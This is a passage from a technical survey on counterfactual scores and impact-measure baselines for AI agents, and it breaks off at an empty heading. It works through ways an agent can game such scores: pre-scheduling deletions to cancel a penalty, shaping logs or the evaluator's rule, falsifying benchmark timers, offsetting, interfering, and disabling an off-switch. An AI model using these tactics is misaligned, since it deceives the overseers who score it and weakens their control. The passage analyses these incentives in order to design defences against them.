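Oesterheld notes that standard causal graphs cannot represent this connection. The copies remain correlated even after we take their common source code into account, because they compute the same thing. One repair is to add a variable for the algorithm's output, as a common cause of what both copies do. Intervening on that variable changes both copies, while intervening on one machine changes only the copy it runs. By "override", the developer could mean either intervention.

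### How an overseer's scoring changes the agent

Oesterheld mainly asks how such an agent behaves when it tries to maximise the score an overseer gives its actions. The overseer estimates how good the outcome is, using either ordinary conditional probabilities or an intervention on the action. The agent also predicts its score in one of these two ways. If their methods differ, which one determines what the agent does?

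What the overseer sees determines whether its method or the agent's own decision theory settles the choice. If the overseer counts the money after the boxes have been opened, the score depends on the money alone, so the agent's theory settles it. Suppose instead that the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, and that the predictor is 90% reliable. An evidential overseer then gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two, so any agent that wants a high score takes one. A causal overseer always gives 1,000 more for two boxes, so any such agent takes two.

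| What the overseer sees | Causal agent, evidential overseer | Evidential agent, causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The money | Two boxes | One box |
| Only the choice | One box | Two boxes |

Oesterheld proves this for single decisions by agents that have already learned how their world works, assuming the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Designers who want the overseer to settle such questions should have it assign the score before it sees any results. This makes the score less accurate and may slow down learning. If the overseer sees both the action and its results, the designer has to give the agent and the overseer the same decision theory.

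Once the agent has acted, causal and evidential theorists agree that ordinary conditional probabilities give the best estimate of how much good was done. But an agent scored on that estimate learns to reason evidentially. So in these cases a causal overseer can't use the same score both to report the result accurately and to give the incentive it thinks right.

### What reinforcement learning does by itself

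Most developers don't choose a decision theory for their agents. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how common learning algorithms behave when the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. In its example, a developer has a self-driving car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Careful driving gives better results while other drivers don't know which style the car is using. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of it, and journeys take much longer. The experiment missed this because it only measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, when other drivers couldn't predict it.

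Their version of Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference numerically. Let p be the probability that the policy takes only the opaque box. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box is worth 10 if full, and the transparent box adds 5.

- The expected reward for taking one box is 10p.
- The expected reward for taking both is 10p + 5.
- The average reward of the policy is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

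Taking both boxes looks better by 5 for every value of p, yet the average reward rises with p. The best policy always takes one box and earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. The agent that bet on a miracle faced the same pattern, with values of 10p and 10p + 1.

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate a value for each action, get those values right in the long run and increasingly pick the best action. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action the agent takes under it is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring early can get stuck taking one box, but only because it never finds out that taking both looks better.

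Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in one of two cities, and the agent survives if it goes to the other. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An algorithm that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value can't do that, so it keeps switching which city it favours. The ratifiable policy is also the best one here, so ratifiability isn't always a defect.

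Bell and colleagues mention learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions as a possible solution. In principle this avoids the failure in Newcomb's problem, but they leave open how practical it is. This approach amounts to intervening on the policy, which the predictor can see, unlike the action.

### No single notion for every context

It is natural to hope for one rule that gets all these cases right. Elga proves that this is impossible for anyone who wants to bet on a probably true theory and also wants to take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem about the past. Let D be a deterministic theory that is probably true. Let H be the claim that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. In the first problem, you raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right. In the second, you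 very much want H to be true, but you also slightly prefer to keep your hand down. Since you can't affect 1900, causal reasoning says that you should keep it down. Write P_up and P_down for your probabilities when you suppose each option:

1. To endorse D in the first problem, you need P_up(D) > P_down(not D).
2. To keep your hand down in the second, however slight that preference is, you need P_down(H) ≥ P_up(H).
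3. If D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true. So P_up(H) ≥ P_up(D).
4. If H is true and you keep your hand down, D must be false. So P_down(not D) ≥ P_down(H).
5. Steps 4, 2 and 3 together give P_down(not D) ≥ P_up(D), which contradicts step 1.

The proof doesn't refer to miracles or backtracking, so it also applies to cleverer rules of the same general kind. Elga suggests exploring a theory that holds the laws fixed in some decisions and the past in others. It is hard to say which to hold fixed in a given decision, especially when the decision combines both problems.

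Holguín and Teitel think we should expect this from counterfactuals. Some counterfactuals even involve large-scale changes to the laws. In the nineteenth century, Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light with a spinning cogwheel. We can truly say that if he had got the same results with a slightly faster wheel, light would have been slightly faster, though in another conversation we can truly say that some other part of the apparatus would have been different.

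Thinking about decisions rules out some readings of counterfactuals but leaves more than one. Suppose someone at a tenth-floor window says that they would jump only if there were a net. That can be true, but it is no reason to jump. Holguín and Teitel develop Dorr's examples of Frank and Lavinia, supposing that each is nearly sure to waste all their money on lottery tickets tomorrow. Frank cares most about not having spent his career defending a false law. If counterfactuals always keep the past fixed, the law would probably be false if he didn't buy the tickets, so he should buy them. In their version, Lavinia is convinced that actual history is the best possible and cares most about its having happened. If counterfactuals always keep the laws fixed, history would probably have been different if she didn't buy the tickets, so she should buy them too. Both conclusions are absurd, so Holguín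 and Teitel infer that we sometimes keep the laws fixed and sometimes the past. They also allow that everyday counterfactuals may instead be only a rough guide to good decisions.

Either way, a designer can't justify one notion by showing that it is the correct meaning of "would have". But unlike Frank and Lavinia, who can't change what they care about, the designer writes the payoffs. The score shouldn't depend on whether an override took place if the method overrides an action, or on the seed if the method changes the seed. If other people or programs can predict the agent, the designer also has to decide whether to compare single actions or whole policies, because an action that looks better in every test can belong to a policy that earns less.

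## What it means to manipulate a counterfactual measure

An agent can raise a counterfactual score by doing better work or by changing the figure that the evaluator subtracts. To tell the two apart, write the score of a policy π as

S(π) = V(π) − C(π)

where V is the measured value of what happened and C is the counterfactual term. Let W(π) be how good the outcome is by the designer's own standard. The score is open to manipulation if the agent can switch from π to another policy π′ for which

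- S(π′) > S(π), so the score rises;
- V(π′) ≤ V(π), so the whole rise comes from a lower counterfactual term;
- W(π′) ≤ W(π), so the designer gains nothing.

If outcomes depend on chance, all four quantities are averages. The signs are reversed for a penalty, which is the actual loss minus the counterfactual loss, so the agent gains when the counterfactual loss goes up. The definition doesn't require the agent to plan to cheat, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

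Cheating on V is a different problem, and a fixed comparison doesn't prevent it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) tests AI agents on writing fast programs for graphics processors and compares the results with the limits of the hardware, which no program can change. Its checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. In 134 of them, the agent had overridden functions that measure running time, which falsified the record of what happened but left the standard of comparison unchanged.

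An agent can change the counterfactual term by preparing the alternative in advance, by changing the records, or by changing the evaluator's rule.

### Preparing the alternative in advance

Suppose the clean-up agent begins every run by scheduling a second job, which later deletes the same 10 records if they still exist. The disk is nearly full, the agent cleans up as before, and the server loses 16 records. If the evaluator overrides the clean-up, the scheduled job still deletes the 10 records. The counterfactual loss is therefore also 16, so the charge falls from 10 to 0.

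Backtracking and statistical-mechanical counterfactuals don't prevent this manipulation. The scheduled job still runs whether the evaluator changes the seed bit, the disk or only the probabilities, so the counterfactual loss rises by 10 and the charge falls by 10.

The evaluator can prevent this by starting the comparison earlier. If the agent had done nothing from the beginning of the run, nobody would have scheduled the job and the loss would have been 6, so the charge is 10 again. Impact measures with an inaction baseline involve the same choice of starting point, and investigators face a similar difficulty when harm would have happened anyway.

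### Changing the records

An intervention gives a charge of 10 whether or not the server logs the disk's state, because the evaluator can infer that state from the clean-up. The log would matter only if the other evidence left the disk's state in doubt.

The agent removes the same 16 records whatever the log shows, but under the statistical-mechanical rule its penalty is 14 without the log and 10 with it. It therefore gains by getting the disk's state logged. If the records were obsolete and the agent earned credit for removing them, the credit would also be 14 without the log and 10 with it, so the agent would gain by keeping the disk's state out of the log. It would gain even more from a log that showed only the seed bit, which would raise the credit to 16.

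| How the evaluator works out the alternative | Original charge | With a deletion scheduled | With the disk's state logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the clean-up | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Backtrack to a different seed bit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Backtrack to a different disk | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| Statistical-mechanical rule | 14 | 4 | 10 |

### Changing the evaluator's rule

If an agent could choose the closeness rule for backtracking, it would pick one that changes the seed bit when it faces a penalty (a charge of 10) and one that changes the disk when it seeks credit (a credit of 16). An agent that can't choose the rule may still be able to influence it. Suppose the evaluator uses how often the disk's state changed in the past to estimate how easily it could have been different. If the agent keeps the disk in the same state, that estimate might fall from 0.1 to 0.01. With the seed bit's estimate at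 0.1, the charge would then drop from 13.2 to 10.6.

Interventions depend on a causal model, which an agent could also influence. If the evaluator comes to believe that the clean-up triggers the back-up job, the result rises from 10 to 16, which would benefit an agent that earns credit for deletions.

An obvious precaution is to fix the rule for choosing the counterfactual beforehand. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging AI agents a toll before each action with outside effects. The toll is the risk if the agent acts minus the risk if it takes a safe default, with both computed by intervention. For deleting a database table, the default is to log the proposed change without carrying it out. A contract sets the defaults in advance so that the operator can't later pick whichever one makes the toll smallest.

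Chen points out that the toll has no definite value until the contract also fixes the measure of risk, the models, the boundary within which actions count together, and the policy that the agent is assumed to follow afterwards. The scheduled deletion shows how much the assumed policy can matter. Suppose the disk is nearly full and the toll is calculated on the assumption that the agent will go on to clean up. Scheduling the deletion then has a toll of zero, because the clean-up would destroy the 10 records anyway. The clean-up also has a toll of zero, because by then the scheduled job would destroy them. The agent therefore destroys 10 records without incurring any toll. If the toll is instead calculated on the assumption that the agent will do nothing afterwards, scheduling the deletion has a toll of 10.

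### A price that ignores the buyer's own bid

Economists have solved a version of this problem for auctions. A seller wants an item to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know how much they value it. If winners pay what they bid, each bidder has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* explains William Vickrey's solution, which is to charge the winner the second-highest bid.

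Suppose three bidders value the item at $10, $7 and $4. If they bid honestly, the first wins and pays $7. The first bidder would get the same result with any other bid above $7, and with a bid below $7 would lose an item they value at $3 more than its price. The second bidder could win only by bidding more than $10, and would then pay $10 for an item they value at $7.

The same idea works for choices among any set of outcomes. Each bidder i reports a value vᵢ(a) for every outcome a, and the auctioneer picks the outcome a\* with the highest total. Bidder i then makes the Clarke payment:

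max_b Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(b) − Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a\*)

The first sum is the most the other bidders could have had without i, and the second is what they actually get. The payment is therefore the loss that i causes them. An honest bidder's net gain is vᵢ(a\*) minus this payment, which is

Σⱼ vⱼ(a\*) − max_b Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(b)

Bidder i's payoff is a score of the form V − C. The counterfactual term C doesn't depend on the bidder's report, so the bidder can gain only by raising the total V, and an honest report already leads the auctioneer to the highest total. Some training algorithms likewise subtract a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's action.

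The result assumes that bidders care only about the value they receive minus what they pay, and that each bidder's value depends only on that bidder's own information. It also covers only what a bidder can gain by changing their own report. The $10 bidder could instead change the alternative that sets the price, by persuading the $7 bidder in advance to offer $4. The $10 bidder would still win the item but pay only $4.

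The proof works however the auctioneer computes the counterfactual term, as long as the bidder's report doesn't affect it. The auctioneer can therefore condition on the other bids but not on the winner's. Suppose the item is an oil field, and rivals' bids tend to be about 70% of the winner's. If the auctioneer charges the most likely rival bid given the winner's own bid, someone who bids $10 pays $7, while someone who bids $8 pays $5.60. Bidders would again have a reason to bid too little. Backtracking has the same defect if the auctioneer uses the winner's bid to infer background facts, such as how promising a survey of the field was.

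### Learning processes an agent cannot steer

A similar problem arises when an agent has to learn its reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into reward, while it is already acting. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. They define two properties:

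- A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent ends up with is the same whatever policy it follows.
- It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent only discovers those facts. Formally, for every reward function R and every complete history h of actions and observations, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where μ ranges over the possible environments.

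If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds of each career are even whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

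Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

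Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent that has to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it instead has to maximise the function that people would have put there had they never turned it on. In general, the designer fixes a default policy and uses the reward function that the agent would have learned by following that policy.

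They tested this in a small grid where every step cost 0.1 and the father was closer than the mother. The default policy was to go to the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as correct:

| What the parents would say | True reward, ordinary agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
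| Either answer, always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking. Its reward function then remained an even mixture of the banker and doctor rewards, so it pursued the banker's money and gave itself a score of 4.9.

A counterfactual term can have the same two properties. If the evaluator compares the clean-up run with a run in which the agent does nothing from the start, the counterfactual loss is 6Q. This loss depends only on the disk, a background variable, so the term is uninfluenceable.

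The statistical-mechanical term isn't even unriggable. If the disk's state is logged, the counterfactual loss is 6 on days when the disk is nearly full, which is half of them, and 0 on the rest, so it averages 3. Without the log, it is always 2. The averages differ because the rule also conditions on a decision to do nothing, which suggests that the disk wasn't nearly full. Evidence alone can't change the average, because estimates that follow the laws of probability have the same average however much the evidence reveals. An evaluator who instead updates on any available log and then overrides the decision gets an average of 3 with or without logging.

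Backtracking is riggable too, because adding a random draw to the policy, the trick described earlier, can raise the average counterfactual loss.

The guarantee assumes that the designer fixes the default policy in advance and that the agent's policy doesn't affect the initial probabilities of the environments. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to settle a great deal beforehand. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that an agent may still have a reason to seek information about its reward function by undesirable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

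An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can still change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "uninfluenceable" more strictly, to mean that whatever policy the AI system follows, a person's reward function develops exactly as it would have if the system had taken no action.

### A test on the causal graph

Designers often don't need any numbers to check whether an agent has an incentive to manipulate something. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a graph of the agent's decision, its utility (the score it maximises) and the other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. They then ask whether the agent could gain by using its decision to control a variable X.

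To define this, they imagine that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else still responds to the actual decision. Write U for the utility and U_{X_d} for the utility in this imagined case. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what the agent observes and for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every decision. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't affect the utility. For every graph that does have a complete path, some equations that fit the graph create an incentive, though others may not.

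In one example, a system recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making those opinions more extreme or predictable. The proposed remedy is to reward the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system's effect on opinions then no longer changes its reward.

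For a counterfactual score, X is the term C. If no path leads from the agent's decision to C, switching policies can't change C, so the agent can't manipulate the score under this definition. In the clean-up example, comparing with doing nothing from the start passes this test. Overriding only the clean-up fails if the agent can schedule a deletion first, and the statistical-mechanical rule fails if the agent can affect the log. With backtracking, the policy affects C, so the graph has to treat the choice of policy as the decision. A graph that included only the clean-up decision would miss this path.

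The theorem covers a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. It also assumes that the designer knows the causal structure and that the background variables are independent. It doesn't show how strong an incentive is or why an agent acted. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes these incentives from intentions, which concern an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

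The test still works when the evaluator computes C by backtracking or conditioning, because that calculation is also a process in the world, with inputs that the agent might be able to affect. But the designer has to draw the arrows by asking what an intervention would change. Everitt and colleagues give two graphs that imply the same probabilities under every policy, although only one has an arrow from X to the utility. Conditional probabilities therefore can't show whether controlling X would be useful to the agent. Backtracking can't always show it either, because of the limitation that von Kügelgen and colleagues proved.

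## Baselines for penalising an AI agent's side effects

An impact measure is a counterfactual score in which the counterfactual term is a whole state of the world. Researchers call this state the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form as a task reward minus a weighted distance:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁)

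Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ and aₜ are the state and the agent's action at step t, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far apart two states are, and β sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable β, an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, since there is no other way to make one, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

### Three baselines

Write I(s) for the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Iᵗ(s) for the result of doing nothing for t steps. The literature mainly discusses three baselines:

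| Baseline | Formula | The actual state is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world as it was when the agent started |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = Iᵗ(s₀) | The world if the agent had done nothing since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | The world if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action |

If the distance is the number of records lost, the clean-up agent's penalty is 16 with the starting-state baseline, because all 16 records existed at the start. With either inaction baseline, the penalty is 10, because the back-up job would have overwritten the other 6 anyway.

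*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and points out that each choice of baseline makes an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things as they like them. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange things as people like them. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes, including other people, keep adjusting to what the agent does.

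Counting records only works on a server, so researchers looked for distances that suit any environment. Krakovna and colleagues start from how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y. If the best route takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is γᴺ, where γ is a discount of at most 1, and it is 0 if there is no route. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

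d(sₜ, s′ₜ) = average of max(reach(s′ₜ, s) − reach(sₜ, s), 0)

Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts many more out of reach. Turner and colleagues generalise this with attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any change in how much of each reward the agent could collect:

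penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s, ∅)|

Vᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under reward function i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the do-nothing action. Both measures therefore depend on the baseline and on a second hypothetical, what the agent could go on to do from each of the two states.

### Sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. If it leaves the dish alone, the customer eats the sushi and the world can never return to its starting state. A starting-state baseline counts that as damage, so the agent gains by knocking the dish off the belt. Krakovna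 and colleagues call this interference.

In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, the agent is then penalised at every later step for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting the 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

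They trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and distance, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. With relative reachability (γ = 0.99), the agents behaved as follows:

| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Took the dish | Left the dish | Left the dish |
| Vase | Kept the vase safe | Put the vase back | Kept the vase safe |

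The weight β was chosen separately for each penalty to give the best behaviour, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the failures. The choice of distance measure can matter too, though. With γ = 1, relative reachability does not penalise anything the agent can undo, so lifting the vase incurs no penalty and the agent has no reason to offset it.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. Their agent passed all five tests with the stepwise baseline. When they changed only the baseline, the starting-state version stopped a pallet that it should have left alone, and the inaction version put a rescued vase back on the belt. These environments are tiny, and the agents that planned ahead had perfect models of them. The experiments show that the incentives exist, but give little evidence of how strong they would be in a large language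 model.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later defined an incentive to interfere exactly. The incentive exists if, when the task reward is removed and only the side-effects term is left, some policy scores higher than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible under the baseline policy. In the sushi world, agents that used an exact version of this reward interfered once per episode without the restriction and never with it. When a neural network approximated the reward, agents interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the restriction and 0.05 times with it.

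The method provably removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. In environments with chance events, its formula samples those events separately for the agent's run and the baseline run, so an agent that does nothing can still end up in a different state from the baseline. Pearl's abduction step avoids this by giving both runs the same background variables.

### Effects that arrive later

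The stepwise baseline can miss delayed side effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the last step, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

Turner and colleagues show how much the penalty can depend on the baseline in a gridworld where the agent will be switched off unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent stays on. An agent that does nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of just 1 point for disabling it immediately. Comparing disabling the switch with being switched off would give a penalty of 250, using their discount factor of 0.996.

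Current agents often face delays of this kind. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Li (2026) as finding that frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt's result was still on its way or the system had delivered the request twice.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The evaluator takes the state after the agent's action and the state after doing nothing, simulates further inaction from both, and compares the results:

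Iᵏ(sₜ) with Iᵏ⁺¹(sₜ₋₁), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

One simulation now contains a falling vase and the other doesn't, so the agent is penalised when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the simulations at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps. But the assumption that the agent does nothing afterwards can be unrealistic. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent that jumps. The agent is penalised for a crash because the rollout doesn't allow it to prepare for landing.

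The scheduled deletion from the clean-up example shows what rollouts change. Suppose the penalty counts lost records and ignores records saved. The agent can delete 10 records itself, schedule a job that deletes them later, or schedule the job and then cancel it in time:

| Baseline | Deletes the records | Schedules the deletion | Schedules, then cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 16 | 16 | 6 |
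| Inaction | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without rollouts, the agent can let the scheduled job destroy the records and incur no penalty. With rollouts, it is penalised for scheduling the job, but the penalty is the same whether or not it cancels the job, so it has no reason to cancel. The designer could give it 10 points back for cancelling, but rewarding agents for improving on the default would also reward them for saving the customer's sushi.

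### When undoing an action is right

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this flaw with an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the default outcome is an open door and a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline compares the result with a house whose door never opened, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

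Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous example. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps rolling by default. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it stops later. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty, while stopping would probably add one.

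In both examples, the agent should offset an earlier action. Putting the vase back on the belt is also offsetting, but it defeats the purpose of the task. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, whereas the inaction baseline allows both. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in 2019, but in 2020 they recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode.

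The task reward then has to prevent harmful offsetting. In the vase example, Vika suggests rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is intact instead of once for lifting it. If that isn't possible, the designer can restart the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward, so that the new starting point includes the rescued vase.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding an agent for being in states where its task is finished. The rewards may be large enough to outweigh the penalty for other damage in those states. Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps receiving rewards after it has finished also has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest instead using a causal graph to forbid the agent from undoing the effects of reaching its goal, while letting it undo everything else. This would distinguish the vase case from the door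 case, but the designer has to know the graph, and they leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares each plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then close a door it has just gone through but have no reason to reverse something it did a year ago. Reversing old actions can be harmful because people may have made decisions that depend on them.

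### Restricting one's own options

Stuart Armstrong's post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) describes an agent that would accept a loss to limit its own future choices. A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty is attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary reward, for reaching a red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps and stays at least 7 squares from the red button, the robot's distance from it at the start.

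With the starting-state baseline and an illustrative discount of 0.9 per step, the red button is worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 to the robot at the start. At the closest point of the direct route it is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, which gives a penalty of 0.25. Suppose the robot can temporarily disable its ability to move south, towards the red button, so that reaching it always takes at least seven turns. The red button is then never worth more than 0.48, so the robot can walk straight to the blue button without being penalised for approaching the red one.

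Armstrong's title mentions only two of the baselines, but the argument covers all three. The inaction baseline works like the starting-state baseline here, because a robot that does nothing stays where it is. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalised once, when it disables the move. It can then walk past the red button without further penalty, because it would have to wait before reaching the button wherever it stood.

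The robot was never going to press the red button, so giving up the ability to press it lowers the penalty without better protecting anything in the world. This is manipulation in the sense defined earlier, except that the robot changes what it could do next instead of the baseline. A penalty based on the number of lost records gives no such incentive, because that number doesn't depend on what the agent could do next. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can also escape some penalties based on its own hypothetical actions by delegating to another agent.

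### When doing nothing is dangerous

With a do-nothing baseline, an agent gets no penalty for harm that doing nothing would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues pointed this out in 2019 with the example of an agent driving along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Lindner and colleagues add that starting the baseline earlier doesn't always help. If the agent takes over from a human driver on a motorway, the car is already moving in the starting state, so doing nothing from then on also ends in a crash.

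The obvious fix is a different default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues consider such a default hard to define without referring to a particular task, and Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

Chaotic environments cause the opposite problem. If an agent's smallest movement eventually changes the weather, the world in which it acts differs enormously from the world in which it doesn't, so any ordinary action gets a huge penalty. The agent then either does nothing or, if the designer lowers β, is no longer deterred from doing real damage. Lindner and colleagues take up a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single histories. The evaluator would work out how likely each state is given the agent's actions and how likely it is given the baseline actions, averaging over everything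 else. As far as Lindner and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had built an impact measure this way.

Such a measure resembles the statistical-mechanical account, and "given" can mean either overriding the agent's action or conditioning on it. If the evaluator overrides the clean-up agent's action both times, the server loses an average of 13 records with the clean-up and 3 without it, so the penalty is 10. If the evaluator conditions on the action, the penalty is 14, as under Loewer's rule. Averaging over the weather is useful in either case, but only overriding the action avoids blaming the agent for the back-up job.

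### Who decides to do nothing?

The starting-state baseline is a record of the past, not a counterfactual, and it gives the right answer only if nothing else would have changed. The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines are both interventions. The inaction baseline replaces the agent's policy with the do-nothing action from the first step onwards, while the stepwise baseline replaces it for a single step.

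This is easy to overlook when an agent learns the baseline from experience. The agents in the 2020 gridworlds learned it by recording what happened after they did nothing. Because they saw the whole state of their world and explored at random, their records matched what an override would have produced. But a deployed agent has reasons for doing nothing. The clean-up agent mostly does nothing when the disk has space, so a baseline learned from its own inaction would underestimate the loss.

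An evaluator that backtracks would instead look for a past in which the program, running exactly as written, does nothing. This sounds attractive in the winding road example. A competent driving program would never let go of the steering wheel on a bend, so the nearest past in which it does nothing might be one in which the car is parked. In that baseline, nobody crashes and the coffee doesn't spill.

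But the circumstances that would have led an agent to do nothing can differ from the actual ones in many other ways. Suppose the clean-up agent cleans a nearly full disk unless an administrator has already deleted the same 10 records. The disk was nearly full, no administrator had deleted anything, and the server lost 16 records. The evaluator can suppose three things:

- The agent did nothing because of an override. The loss is 6 and the penalty is 10.
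- The agent did nothing because the disk had space. The loss is 0 and the penalty is 16.
- The agent did nothing because the administrator had already deleted the records. The loss is 16 and the penalty is 0.

An agent that holds back only when somebody else has already done the damage would therefore look harmless under the last version. Training on that penalty could favour such a policy, since it lowers the penalty without saving any records. Some programs also have no input that makes them do nothing, so the baseline doesn't exist for them. Using the parked car as the baseline would penalise the agent for every effect of the journey, including those the passenger asked for. A designer who wants a baseline without a crash does better to write a safe default policy and impose it by intervention.

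Making an agent do nothing is slightly different from not deploying it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the world without a deployed agent transition probabilities separate from those for any action the agent could take. They call an agent's performance detrimental if it falls below the value of that world. This baseline also involves an intervention, but on the decision to deploy the agent rather than on its actions.

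### Penalties for language-model agents

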